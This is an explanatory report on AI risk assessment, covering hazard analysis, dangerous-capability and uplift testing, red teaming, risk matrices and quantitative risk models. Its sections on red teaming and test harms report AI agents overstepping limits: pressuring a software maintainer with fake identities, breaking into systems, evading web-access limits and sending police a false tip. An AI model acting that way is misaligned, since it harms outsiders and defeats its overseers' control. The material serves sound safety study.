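In an older hospital study, *Assessing the validity of prospective hazard analysis methods*, Potts, Anderson and colleagues (2014) ran workshops with two separate teams on a London service that monitors patients taking the blood-thinning drug warfarin. Each team had five participants with matching backgrounds, and both used the same map of the service's tasks. One team spent six hours on a healthcare version of FMEA and found 72 risks. The other spent two hours on a method in which facilitators ask "what if" questions about each task, and found 61.

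Fewer than half the risks on either list appeared on the other. Both lists also overlapped little with the risks the service already knew about from investigations of past incidents, staff interviews and governance board meetings. The same facilitators ran both workshops, which if anything should have made the results more alike.

The difference may come from the people as much as from the methods. Potts and colleagues cite an earlier test in which two groups applied FMEA to the same process and found only a few risks in common. Either way, a long list from one careful workshop is no evidence that it is complete. A hospital with six hours available might do better to hold two short workshops, with different people and methods, than one long one.

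### Lists of known harms and records of incidents

Assessors can also start from a published list of harms. *LLM Harms* (Chen, Atkinson and colleagues, 2025) arranges the harms of large language models by stage, from those that arise before development, through harmful output and deliberate misuse, to harm in later applications. An assessor can go through such a list and ask whether each harm could happen in this case, and to whom. This takes hours instead of days and can help a team notice harms outside its own expertise.

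Lists of harms include only those that someone has already described, and they use terms general enough to fit many systems. Khlaaf points out that they don't show how a harm would arise in a particular system or how likely it is. A list might include "unequal quality of service", but the hospital would still have to work out that this could mean slower answers for patients who write in a second language.

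Records of real incidents are more concrete. In *When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment*, Govers, Šćepanović and Quercia (2026) gave workshop teams a tool that retrieved related cases from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports. Teams assessing a companion chatbot read about real romance frauds involving such chatbots, which made the risk easier to discuss.

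An incident enters a database only if harm has occurred, someone has connected it to the system, and someone has reported it. *An AI-assisted, failure mode-based toolkit for proactive risk management in radiotherapy* (2026) notes that underreporting is common even in hospital reporting systems. A new type of system has no incidents yet. Slow or scattered harm, such as thousands of patients each waiting a little longer, may never appear as an incident.

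User complaints can reveal some hazards. *Towards Trustworthy AI* (2025) categorised risks reported by users of language models, including emotional dependence on a chatbot and the use of their data in training. The share of reports about a problem depends on how often people notice and mention it, so it doesn't measure how often the problem occurs. Data leaks, for example, may be underreported compared with upsetting replies because users may never learn of them.

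### Consulting the people affected

People who work with a system, or depend on its decisions, know things that lists of hazards leave out. A nurse might tell the hospital's assessors that patients often begin a message by requesting a repeat prescription and mention the serious symptom in the last line. If the software cuts off long messages, it could miss that symptom. The assessors can identify this hazard by combining what the nurses know about how patients write with what the engineers know about the length limit, since neither group knows both.

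Consultation also helps decide what counts as harm. In the trial by Rismani and colleagues, the artists raised concerns about creativity, access to artistic tools, and their own reputation and identity. The researchers turned these concerns into losses for the STPA. An engineering team working alone might have considered only image quality and offensive content.

*Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) cites research showing that existing tools for responsible AI often treat end users as an afterthought. The paper's method has a set of interview questions for each of six groups: leaders, designers, developers, deployers, end users and affected communities. Outside assessors ask these questions and also examine the data, models and test results. The researchers tried the method on a company's tool for tagging documents and a public agency's tool for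 allocating housing assistance, and report early evidence that it can find problems specific to one system.

Separate interviews are useful because the groups have different interests. A nurse may not want to say in front of a manager that colleagues skip the routine pile on busy days.

However, people can report only what they have experienced or can imagine. A patient whose urgent message went to the routine pile knows that the answer was late but not why. Consultation is also weakest for those who are hardest to reach. If the hospital surveys patients through its messaging system, it won't hear from those who couldn't use the system and gave up. Assessors could look for these patients through interpreters, carers and community clinics.

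### Stories that make developers look harder

All of these methods depend on people being willing to look for hazards. Nahar, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* ("RAI" stands for responsible AI), studied developers who were unwilling. In 2023 they spent about 22 hours observing meetings and working sessions at one technology organisation, and interviewed some of its staff. The organisation had templates, training and a supportive governance team, but one data scientist skipped the fairness and validation sections of a design template. Another, when asked about possible concerns, immediately said the project had none.

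Nahar and colleagues suspect that staff had learned from news coverage to think of AI harm as bias by race or gender. If a project used neither, staff assumed it was safe and did not consider privacy, physical safety or other groups.

The researchers then tested whether stories could change this. In one of their examples, software that schedules lift repairs keeps postponing work on the accessible lift because few people use it, until the one employee who needs it is trapped inside for hours. A program built on OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote similar stories about each participant's project. It looked for people whom developers might overlook, rewrote dull stories to make them more surprising, and chose those with the most severe harm. For comparison, GPT-4o also wrote stories from a single simple prompt.

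The study had 29 participants, most of whom were not already advocates of responsible AI. Each looked for harms in a project of their own, first without stories and then, for a different fairness goal, with either ordinary or surprising ones. The averages per person were:

| | Group given ordinary stories | Group given surprising stories |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes on the first task, without stories | 7.5 | 5.4 |
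| Minutes on the second task, with stories | 8.3 | 16.6 |
| New categories of harm named in the second task | 0.31 | 1.38 |

The group that read surprising stories took about twice as long on the second task as the other group and named more than four times as many new categories of harm. One participant, who worked on code generation, had said that societal harm in that field was very low, and had listed none in the first task. After reading the stories, the participant accepted that the tool might be biased in how it handled code from non-English speakers.

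The result is promising, but it comes from a small sample and one session led by a researcher. Extra time can reflect confusion or reading as well as careful thought. The researchers counted categories of harm but did not test whether those harms would occur, so a longer list could include more false alarms. An automated check rated 89% of the surprising stories as relevant to the system, compared with 98% of the ordinary ones. Stories chosen for their severity might also draw attention away from smaller, everyday harms.

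Evidence of lasting change is even weaker. Two months later the researchers contacted 25 participants, and nine replied. All six respondents who had read surprising stories described changes to their work, such as recruiting more varied people for data collection, but participants who had changed something may have been more likely to reply.

### Using AI to find hazards

Language models can also carry out parts of the analysis. Qi, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Safety Analysis in the Era of Large Language Models*, had ChatGPT apply STPA to a car's emergency brake and to a system that manages electricity demand. They found ChatGPT too unreliable without human intervention, but thought that with careful design it might outperform experts. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025) suggests that STPA suits language models better than FMEA because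 it is more systematic and therefore easier to turn into prompts.

Nair, Court and colleagues (2026), in *Use of Large Language Models to Enhance Failure Mode and Effects Analysis*, tested whether AI could add to work that experts had already done. They studied software that plans radiation treatment for cancer. Human teams had analysed it twice before, and the second analysis had listed 290 possible failures. Staff now asked four language models for more, and the models produced 190 candidates:

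- 44 (23%) were too vague, implausible or outside the software's workflow.
- 67 (35%) were duplicates.
- 79 (42%) were new and made sense.

The failure that the experts ranked highest was a new one, in which staff skip their own quality check because they assume the software has already done it. The next two also concerned unclear responsibility. Two groups of users in South Africa agreed that people could become complacent in this way, but said their own procedures made it less likely. The 79 new failures show that the earlier experts had missed things, but they don't show how much the AI missed.

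AI seems to help people find risks less when the task requires specialist knowledge. Govers and colleagues ran ten workshops with 54 people, some with an AI assistant and some without. For a companion chatbot, teams with AI listed 96 risks and teams without it listed 80, and raters found the risks from teams with AI more plausible and more severe. For a system that helps allocate donated kidneys, teams with AI listed 46 risks and teams without it listed 42, with no significant difference in plausibility or severity.

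The human participants more often identified societal and long-term risks, while the AI mostly identified mistakes a model might make. In Nair's study, by contrast, the AI's most important findings were about staff roles, possibly because some of the staff gave the models user guides and repeatedly refined their questions. Workshop participants also became less critical of the AI's suggestions when time was short, which is when teams are most likely to rely on them.

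*Privy* (2025) gave practitioners either an AI-assisted form or an ordinary template for assessing privacy risks. Privacy experts gave the AI-assisted assessments higher ratings for both the risks identified and the measures proposed. Practitioners often used the AI's descriptions to find risks they had overlooked.

Software can also force a model to be systematic. For each control action in an STPA, the tool built by Tetteh and colleagues creates a separate space for each of four ways the action could become unsafe. The model must fill each space or explain why it doesn't apply. But the model itself maps who controls what. If it leaves out the hospital's managers, the tool creates no space for their decisions about shifts, and the analysis will still look complete.

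With this tool, models from five companies listed between 45 and 183 unsafe control actions per system, which is a lot for people to check. Tetteh and colleagues warn that the output of such tools can also include nonexistent safety standards or requirements too vague to test. Stronger models seem to find more. When the tool analysed its own design, a strong pair of models covered 26 of the researchers' 29 safety principles for such tools, while a weaker pair covered 15. Trials with older models may therefore understate what current ones can do.

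Even a strong model can miss hazards that are rare or that arise only when several factors interact. *From Safety Documentation to Safety Knowledge Support* (2026), a paper on medical devices, therefore treats AI as a way to cover more hazards and show reviewers what remains uncertain, without claiming to produce a complete list of hazards. It recommends that qualified engineers check the evidence behind each suggested hazard before accepting it, and record their reasons.

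## Testing the system for dangerous abilities and behaviour

Analysis on paper can show that the hospital's sorter might put an urgent message in the routine pile, but not whether this would happen to one urgent message in a hundred or one in five. That depends on how the model responds to the way real patients write. Developers train a model on data instead of designing its behaviour piece by piece, so they often have to run it to find out what it can do.

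### Four things to measure

An *ability* test measures what a system can do when testers try to get its best performance, while a *tendency* test measures how often it does harmful things unprompted. A model may be able to write malicious code but never do so unless asked, or it may have modest skills and use them recklessly. A good result on one kind of test is therefore only weak evidence that the model would do well on the other.

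Tendency scores depend heavily on the test setup. In April 2026 Anthropic gave a limited group of customers access to a new model, Claude Mythos Preview. *Reckless Agentic Behavior* summarises part of the model's system card, the test report a developer publishes with a new model. Mythos Preview failed one test of reckless behaviour 0.8% of the time, compared with 25.0% for the older Claude Opus 4.5. In coding tasks where testers had already written the start of the model's response, it acted destructively 18–25% of the time, compared with 40–48% for Claude Opus 4.6. The new model did better in both comparisons, but the 0.8% figure alone would be far too reassuring.

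Anthropic's monitoring also found Mythos Preview getting round restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of its responses. At a rate of 0.01%, ten million responses would include 1,000 such cases. In its risk report, Anthropic concluded that the model did not have dangerous goals of its own, but noted that it was sometimes willing to misbehave to complete a task.

Assessors also need to compare *performance for different groups*, because an average can hide a serious problem. Suppose the hospital's sorter misplaces 50 of 1,000 past urgent messages in a test, or 5%. If 100 of those messages came from patients writing in a second language, and the sorter misplaced 20 of them, its error rate was 20% for this group and about 3% for everyone else. Small groups are the hardest to test well because examples are scarce. Collecting those 100 messages would take half a year, and someone would have to pick the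 urgent ones out of 100,000.

*Human uplift* is how much better people do a task with the system's help. In an uplift study, one group attempts a task with the model, another attempts it without, and graders compare the results. The hospital could use this method to check whether nurses reach urgent messages sooner with the sorter than by reading in order of arrival. Developers of general models use it mainly to measure uplift on harmful tasks. The Singapore Consensus, a statement of research priorities (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), lists uplift studies among the most urgent work on biological and chemical weapons.

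### A biological weapons evaluation from start to finish

The April 2026 system card for Mythos Preview includes an uplift study in virology.

Testers first describe who might cause the harm and what help that person would need. Anthropic separates two cases for chemical and biological weapons. In CB-1, a model helps people make weapons that already exist, and in CB-2, it helps them create new ones. Each is a capability threshold, a level of ability at which the company has said stronger safeguards must be in place. The cases need different tests because making existing weapons depends mostly on applying existing knowledge, while creating new ones depends mostly on original research.

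Testing whether volunteers can build a weapon would be unethical, so testers choose a safer task that requires some of the same skills. Anthropic used several such tasks, including a trial in which people wrote a virology protocol (a set of laboratory instructions). The trial tested whether people knew what to do, not whether they could do it in a laboratory, so success may overstate the danger.

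**Elicitation.** Testers then try to bring out the model's full ability. A model that refuses to answer would get a low score without lacking the knowledge, and an attacker might find a way past the refusal. Elicitation usually involves several kinds of work:

- Testers switch off filters and use a version of the model that does not refuse.
- They give it the tools a real attacker would have, such as web search or software for running code.
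- They try different prompts and ways of dividing up the task, and allow plenty of computing time.
- They read the failed attempts to see whether the model lacked the ability or the test was broken.

The computing time matters because models do much better on complex problems when they can generate more intermediate steps before answering, as Bengio and colleagues explain in the *International AI Safety Report*. Elicitation has no clear end point because another prompt or tool might always raise the score. METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced models, wrote in April 2025 that it had evaluated OpenAI's o3 in a relatively short time and with only simple supporting software. It expected higher scores with more elicitation effort.

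Graders in the virology trial counted *critical failures*, mistakes serious enough to ruin the protocol. *Section 2*, a summary of the system card's risk evaluations, gives the averages for the three Claude models, and *claude mythos preview* gives the figure for people who had only the internet.

| Help available | Average critical failures |
|---|---|
| Internet only | 11.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.6 |
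| Claude Opus 4.6 | 6.6 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 4.3 |

People with Mythos Preview had 63% fewer critical failures than people with only the internet. None of them produced a complete protocol. The newer Opus 4.6 did worse than Opus 4.5, which suggests that a difference of one failure may be due to the participants as much as the model.

The result depends strongly on what the model is compared with. Mythos Preview reduced failures by 7.3 compared with the internet alone, but by only 2.3 compared with Opus 4.6. If a developer compares each model only with its predecessor, every step can look small while the total uplift keeps growing. Comparing with an internet-only group avoids this problem, though a comparison with the previous model is still useful for judging what the new release adds to the help people can already get.

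No single score was decisive, so Anthropic also considered other tests. Mythos Preview scored 0.574 on virology questions that included images, while human experts scored 0.221. In a separate trial built around a catastrophic scenario, no plan was both likely to succeed and much improved by the model's help. According to *Claude Mythos Preview*, another summary of the system card, experts who probed the model gave it a median rating of 2 out of 4, labelled "force multiplier", and none gave it the highest rating.

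The virology results show why ability and uplift need separate tests. The model far outscored experts on individual questions, yet people using it still had more than four critical failures per protocol. A protocol has many steps that must all work together, and a person with less knowledge may ask the wrong question or miss a bad answer.

Anthropic concluded that Mythos Preview had probably crossed the CB-1 threshold but not CB-2. The model could give specific information that saved experts time, but it made plans too complicated and was poor at judging which ones were feasible. Anthropic's conclusion is reasonable, but it depends more on expert judgement than on a numerical cut-off. The average result is also a poor guide to the best attempt, which matters because one successful attacker would be enough to cause a disaster.

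In June 2026 Anthropic reached the same conclusions about a successor, Mythos 5, but called the CB-2 decision "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. It thought that, without safeguards, Mythos 5 could significantly help attackers with ample resources.

Readers of test results also need to know which version of a model was tested. Epoch AI's *are mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* explains that some people compared OpenAI's GPT-5.5 with an early version of Mythos Preview and found their hacking skills very close. The version customers received was much stronger. Many of the first tests comparing that version with GPT-5.5 were also too easy to show the difference, because both models scored near the maximum.

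### Red teaming

A fixed set of tests covers only problems that someone thought of in advance. In red teaming, testers see the result of each attempt before choosing the next, so they can follow up anything odd.

At the hospital, a few nurses could spend a day writing messages to the sorter. One might notice that it marks a message about chest pain as routine when the patient begins with "sorry to bother you". She could then try other polite openings and other symptoms to see how far the problem extends. A list of hazards probably wouldn't include apologies, and a set of past messages might contain too few of them to reveal the pattern.

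Red teaming finds problems but does not show how common they are, because the testers deliberately look for trouble. The hospital would need a fixed test to measure how often a problem occurs, perhaps using 200 urgent messages with and without an apology at the start. It could rerun the test whenever the developer updates the model.

Researchers at Anthropic take a similar approach to AI *agents*, systems that carry out tasks over many steps with little supervision. They had earlier found that models resorted to blackmail and corporate espionage in invented scenarios. Anthropic has since reported substantial progress on the original blackmail tests, but newer case studies describe other failures, including agents that alter records, hide a change to computer code or coach a human stand-in. These cases show why a good score on earlier tests is not enough to show that an agent is safe. Once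 researchers have a concrete example, they can measure similar failures and build safeguards against them.

A red team that finds nothing may have lacked time, skill or imagination. Its report is more useful if it states how long the testers worked, what access they had and which approaches they tried. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues want faster methods that screen for a broad range of unknown risks before release, which suggests current methods are too slow or too narrow.

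### Outside testers

Outside testers are more independent than a developer's own staff, but their findings depend on what the developer lets them see.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, gets unusually deep access to AI models. According to its *Incident Report*, published in August 2026, developers trust it to switch off the filters that normally block dangerous requests. The public can't use the models in this form, so AISI can measure abilities that an ordinary customer would rarely see. One of its hacking evaluations covered seven models in 122 runs.

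The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Department of Commerce, also tests models under voluntary agreements with developers. One of Anthropic's system cards has a section on biological red teaming with CAISI.

METR tests models and also reviews developers' reasoning. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) argued that the risk from harmful autonomous actions by Anthropic's models was very low, and the company published METR's independent review alongside the report. Reviewers can find weak arguments as well as faulty tests, which matters when the conclusion depends on judgement.

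Findings from outside testers have led to changes in products. In 2025 CAISI found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI system that operates a computer for its user. An attacker could have used them to take control of the agent's session and impersonate the user on other websites. OpenAI said it fixed both within one business day. The product was already public, so this case does not show that outside testing can delay a release.

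In 2025, Apollo Research, an outside tester, advised Anthropic not to deploy an early version of Claude Opus 4 because it deceived people too often. Anthropic released a later version after further training, but its own staff had seen much the same problem, so it might have done so without Apollo's advice.

### Harm caused by the tests themselves

Some tests carry almost no risk to outsiders. The hospital can let its sorter label messages in the background while nurses keep reading them in order of arrival, so the sorter's mistakes don't make any patient wait longer. Agents are harder to test safely because they take actions. If testers connect one to the internet, its mistakes can affect people who never agreed to take part.

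This happened in AISI's hacking evaluation in July 2026. The agents had to find a protected piece of data in a simulated network, and AISI had given them internet access so they could download tools. In 10 of the 122 runs, an agent took action against real people or organisations. Nine of these were among the 43 runs with Mythos 5, and the other was among the 35 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to pressure a maintainer to approve it, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no real-world harm, but said that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

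The score for the challenge showed only whether an agent had found the data. AISI discovered the misbehaviour three days after it began, because its security team noticed unusual network traffic. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe it could not succeed within the rules. This can't be the whole explanation, because agents in other runs misbehaved even when they had what they needed to solve the task properly. AISI had judged open internet access acceptable for older models and did not revisit that decision quickly enough as models improved. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), AISI has since stopped giving agents this access by default.

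Anthropic had similar problems with its own tests. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into other organisations' systems. The instructions told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the real internet. A search of about 141,000 transcripts found three of the cases. While gathering material for METR, staff noticed that this search had missed some transcripts, which contained the fourth case. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found no other cases as severe.

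In its system card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour as "low" instead of "very low" because the incidents had increased its uncertainty.

In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described less severe cases. Models exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, bypassed a fee or access token to reach data, used link-shortening services to evade a limit on web access, and submitted sensitive forms. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal and notified each agency.

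On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent one of the forms to the Philadelphia police while inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On a police site about unsolved murders, it submitted a tip claiming to have seen someone who matched the description, although the page contained no description of a suspect. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the instructions prohibited logging in, buying things and submitting anything destructive, but did not rule out forms in general.

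The police site marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it to investigators. ABC News' *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide* (2026) reports that the police learned of it only when Anthropic contacted them in October, more than eleven weeks later. The police called the delay unacceptable. The underlying fault was that the test let a model act on strangers' websites and relied on a short list of forbidden actions to keep it safe.

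Anthropic attributes most of the October cases to *persistence*, in which Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping when it can't complete a task. The police tip fits this explanation poorly, since no restriction was blocking the model. Rijo (2026) points out in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* that the company did not say how many incidents it found or how many transcripts it reviewed. Without those figures, outsiders can't work out how often such behaviour occurs.

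In response, Anthropic suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such actions. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a tool the company had already built, which detects attempts to escape a test environment, blocks the action before it runs and alerts a person. The company says its newer tools blocked every case in the October report, but it already knew about those cases.

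Suspending internet access protects outsiders but limits the tests. Anthropic had deliberately connected some tests to the internet to see how well Claude handles real tasks, and a simulated website may not reveal the same mistakes. AISI is instead building more selective network controls and monitoring that can stop an action during a test. For its hacking challenge, such controls might let an agent download the tools it needs but not create accounts or send messages.

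## Estimating how likely and how severe each harm is

Tests show how often a system fails, but assessors must also estimate how much harm the failures would cause. The hospital's sorter misplaced 5% of urgent messages in its test, so if the hospital receives 2,000 urgent messages a year, it should expect about 100 to be misplaced. If 10% of those lead to serious harm, such as a stroke that doctors treat too late, the inherent risk is about 10 serious harms a year.

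### Measured numbers and guessed numbers

| Number | Value | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Urgent messages a year | 2,000 | A count from the hospital's records |
| Share of them sorted as routine | 5% | A test on 1,000 past urgent messages |
| Share of misses that cause serious harm | 10% | The doctors' judgement |
| Serious harms a year | 10 | The three numbers above, multiplied |

These inputs are not equally reliable. A test on 1,000 messages is subject to chance, so the true error rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3.7% to 6.5%, which would mean 74 to 130 misses a year. Nobody has measured the 10% chance that a miss causes serious harm, because the sorter has never delayed a real patient. If one doctor puts that chance at 2% and another at 30%, then with 100 misses the first expects 2 serious harms a year and the second expects 30.

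A bigger test of the sorter would therefore do little to make the total more accurate. The hospital would learn more by looking up what happened to past patients whose urgent messages waited over a weekend.

The total also doesn't show which patients are harmed. If patients writing in a second language send a tenth of the urgent messages, as in the test, the 20% error rate on their messages means they will account for 40 of the 100 misses and four of the ten serious harms.

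Nurses who read messages in order of arrival also keep urgent patients waiting, and some of those patients come to harm today, so these ten harms can't be counted as additional. The assessors also need to estimate how many patients are harmed now, because without that number nobody can tell whether the sorter makes patients safer.

### Likelihood-severity grids

For most hazards, organisations don't attempt a calculation like this. They put likelihood and severity into broad bands and look up the risk in a grid, also called a *risk matrix*. The simplest has four cells:

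| | Low severity | High severity |
|---|---|---|
| **High frequency** | Medium risk | High risk |
| **Low frequency** | Low risk | Medium risk |

Larger grids usually have coloured cells, from green for low risk to red for very high. The World Health Organization uses grids for sudden threats to public health, and Australia uses them for drinking water (Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu, 2015, *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*). People can fill in a grid quickly and without training in statistics.

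The ratings depend on choices that don't appear in the finished grid. Vatanpour and colleagues adapted bands from the UK's National Health Service, in which a frequency of 0.00001 to 0.000099 is "very low", 0.001 to 0.0099 is "medium", and anything that will undoubtedly happen is "very high". The hospital's ten serious harms fit all three bands, depending on how they are counted. They are "very low" as a share of all messages (0.00005), "medium" as a share of urgent messages (0.005), and "very high" if the question is whether any will occur in a given year, since some almost certainly will.

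*What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (Cox, 2008) makes the more basic criticism that grids can put risks in the wrong order. Two hazards can also share a cell even if one carries many times the risk of the other. Talbot, a risk practitioner, summarises the paper as showing that typical grids can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, perhaps under 10%.

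The other problem arises when severe harms are rare and mild ones common. Cox considered hazards that follow the rule *frequency = z − severity*, where z is a constant. As an illustration, set z at 0.75, let both scales run from 0 to 1, and divide each into low and high at 0.5. Here are two hazards that fit the rule:

| Hazard | Frequency | Severity | Rating in the grid | Frequency × severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
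| A | 0.40 | 0.35 | Low | 0.14 |
| B | 0.70 | 0.05 | Medium | 0.035 |

Hazard A carries four times the risk of hazard B, but the grid ranks B higher. The ranking is also wrong for every other pair of one medium and one low hazard on this line, because every hazard rated medium has a risk of at most 0.125 and every hazard rated low has a risk above that. Someone who used the grid to pick the riskier hazard in such a pair would be wrong every time, compared with half the time if they tossed a coin.

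In practice, more severe hazards are often less frequent, because organisations work hardest to prevent the worst accidents. Vatanpour and colleagues therefore tested Cox's argument on 12 infections that patients could catch from blood transfusions in Canada. Severity and frequency had a strong negative correlation (−0.81). The grid did hide large differences in risk, since the calculated risks of infections in its green cells differed by up to 1,000-fold.

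However, the grid put none of the real infections in the wrong order. Errors appeared only after the researchers added four invented data points that fitted the trend. Two of these fell in yellow cells, with risks of 0.21 and 0.5, while a common, mild virus with an estimated risk of 10 was in a green cell. The calculated risks also depended partly on judgement, because the researchers had assigned each infection a severity between 10 and 100,000. They concluded that grids should inform decisions but not drive them.

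### Failure-analysis scores

Teams that look for hazards with failure mode and effects analysis often score them as well. They rate severity, occurrence and difficulty of detection from 1 to 10, multiply the three ratings, and start work on the hazard with the highest score. At the hospital, two entries might look like this:

| Hazard | Severity | Occurrence | Difficulty of detection | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
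| The sorter marks a heart attack as routine | 9 | 4 | 7 | 252 |
| A repeat prescription takes an extra day | 3 | 9 | 10 | 270 |

The team would deal with late prescriptions before missed heart attacks. Multiplying the ratings is a mistake because they put hazards in order but don't measure how far apart they are. A severity of 9 may stand for a death and a severity of 3 for a nuisance, but a death is far more than three times as bad. Detection also counts as much as severity, so a trivial problem can move up the list because nobody would notice it.

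Small disagreements over ratings can also reverse the ranking. If the team raised the occurrence rating for missed heart attacks from 4 to 5, that hazard's score would rise to 315. One remedy is to deal first with every hazard rated 9 or 10 for severity, whatever its total score.

People usually defend rough scores as a way to organise a discussion and give a team with dozens of hazards a starting point. If a nurse gives a failure an occurrence score of 8 and an engineer gives it a 3, the nurse may know something about how patients write that the engineer doesn't. Vatanpour and colleagues likewise value grids for getting people to discuss which risks are high and which are low.

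This is a good defence when the score only decides what the team discusses first, but it fails if the organisation acts only on scores above a cut-off. With a cut-off of 260, the hospital would fix the late prescriptions and do nothing about the heart attacks.

### Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, a questionnaire for federal departments, uses points to set a system's impact level. In the May 2026 version, 65 questions add points for risk and 41 add points for mitigation measures.

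| Area | Questions | Maximum points |
|---|---|---|
| Project | 10 | 22 |
| System | 9 | 17 |
| Algorithm | 9 | 15 |
| Type of decision | 1 | 8 |
| Impact on people and the environment | 20 | 52 |
| Data | 16 | 55 |
| **Raw impact score** | **65** | **169** |
| Consultations | 4 | 10 |
| Other mitigation measures | 37 | 67 |
| **Mitigation score** | **41** | **77** |

The department expresses its risk points as a percentage of 169. A result up to 25% puts the system in level I (little or no impact), 26–50% in level II (moderate), 51–75% in level III (high), and 76% or more in level IV (very high).

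If the mitigation score reaches 80% of its maximum, which takes 62 of the 77 points, the department deducts 15% from the raw score. For example, a system with 98 risk points has a raw score of 58%, which is level III. With 62 mitigation points, its score falls to 58 × 0.85 = 49.3%, which is level II. With 61, it gets no deduction and stays in level III.

*How Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment Process and Algorithm Has Evolved* (Kaye, 2024) describes repeated revisions of the tool, but an earlier version with fewer questions had the same 15% deduction rule. One department used an older version to assess a system that helps process benefit claims. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* lists 30 risk points and 29 mitigation points for the system, which got no deduction but was still in level I.

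The drop from level III to level II removes important protections. The Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) sets out proposed wording from the review that led to the directive's amendment in June 2025:

| | Level II | Level III |
|---|---|---|
| Final decision | The system can decide alone, though staff can override it | A human must decide |
| Approval to operate | An assistant deputy minister | The deputy head, the department's top official |
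| Staff training | How to use and explain the system, at a high level | Also its technical aspects, with regular repeats |

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's older *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* also required a human decision and the deputy head's approval at level III but not at level II. The Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* calls for at least one expert reviewer at both levels, but lists plans for keeping the service running during a failure only for levels III and IV.

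The drop could mean that the system refuses someone's benefit claim without a human looking at the case first. The 15% rule gives departments a reason to consult people, check their data and keep audit trails, but it also in effect lets them use such measures in place of a human decision-maker. Departments earn points for having the measures, whether or not anyone has shown how much harm the measures prevent.

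The result can also be too low because departments that don't know the answer to a question must choose the option with the lowest score. This rule is cautious for questions about mitigation, but it makes a system look safer when the question is about risk. Under the Australian guidance, officials should instead choose the higher rating when they are unsure.

Adding up the areas also lets low scores offset high ones. A system with all 52 points for impact and none elsewhere would score 31%, which is level II. No real system would score zero in every other area, but even the maximum impact score cannot put a system in level III by itself. The Australian method avoids this by using the highest rating in any category as the overall rating.

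The Canadian tool's main strengths are that every department answers the same questions and publishes its results. For systems at level II or above, the expert reviewer must check the answers against other evidence and confirm the level. This check should catch some answers that are too favourable, but no reviewer sees a system that a department wrongly places in level I.

### Models that follow a route to harm

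The hospital can count its messages, but the developer of a general model can't count the attacks that criminals will carry out with it. Quantitative risk models deal with this by breaking a route to harm into parts that people can estimate separately. For cyberattacks, one such model is:

*expected damage per year = number of attackers × attacks per attacker per year × chance that an attack succeeds × damage per successful attack*

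An attacker may need to get into a network, run malicious code, spread to other machines and then lock the files, and the attack fails if any of these steps fails. The modeller therefore estimates the chance of each step, given that the earlier ones worked, and multiplies these chances to get the chance that the whole attack succeeds. If an attack has five steps and each works 60% of the time, it succeeds 7.8% of the time. If AI raises the chance of each step to 70%, the attack succeeds 16.8% of the time, more than twice as often.

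Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, built nine models of this kind, covering attacks from amateur phishing to espionage by the most capable states. They set out the general method in a companion paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025). For each type of attack, the work went as follows:

1. *Estimate the risk without AI.* The researchers used reports on past attacks and had an expert review the figures.
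2. *Choose tests of AI ability.* They used two sets of hacking tasks, Cybench and BountyBench.
3. *Link the tests to the risk.* Experts considered an AI that could solve a particular task and estimated how each part of the model would change. They gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lay between them.
4. *Simulate.* A computer picked an expert at random, drew a value for every part of the model from that expert's ranges, and multiplied them. It repeated this many times to produce a spread of possible results, a technique called *Monte Carlo simulation*.

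In each round, the computer used one expert's ranges for every part of the model. An expert who expects many attackers may also expect heavy damage, and mixing different experts' answers would hide such links.

The simulation also corrects an error caused by multiplying best guesses. When a range extends further above the best guess than below it, the average is higher than the best guess. For quantities such as the number of attackers, Murray and colleagues used a distribution whose average is (lowest + 4 × best guess + highest) ÷ 6. If the hospital's doctors give a best guess of 10% and limits of 2% and 30%, the same formula gives an average of 12%, so the hospital should expect 12 serious harms a year instead of 10.

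In seven of the nine models, attackers with the best AI of October 2025 caused more expected damage than attackers without AI. The increase was largest for phishing. The estimated risk rose further when the researchers assumed an AI that could solve every task in both tests. This second estimate is probably more relevant now, because much stronger AI models have come out since the study. None of the four parts of the model explained most of the increase across all nine types of attack.

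The estimated risk was lower with AI than without it in two cases, espionage by the most capable states and ransomware attacks on large companies. One reason was a judgement that the AI tools of the time would hinder skilled attackers. The other was a fault in the method. Some estimates that included AI had much narrower ranges than those without it, which cut off the most damaging outcomes and lowered the average.

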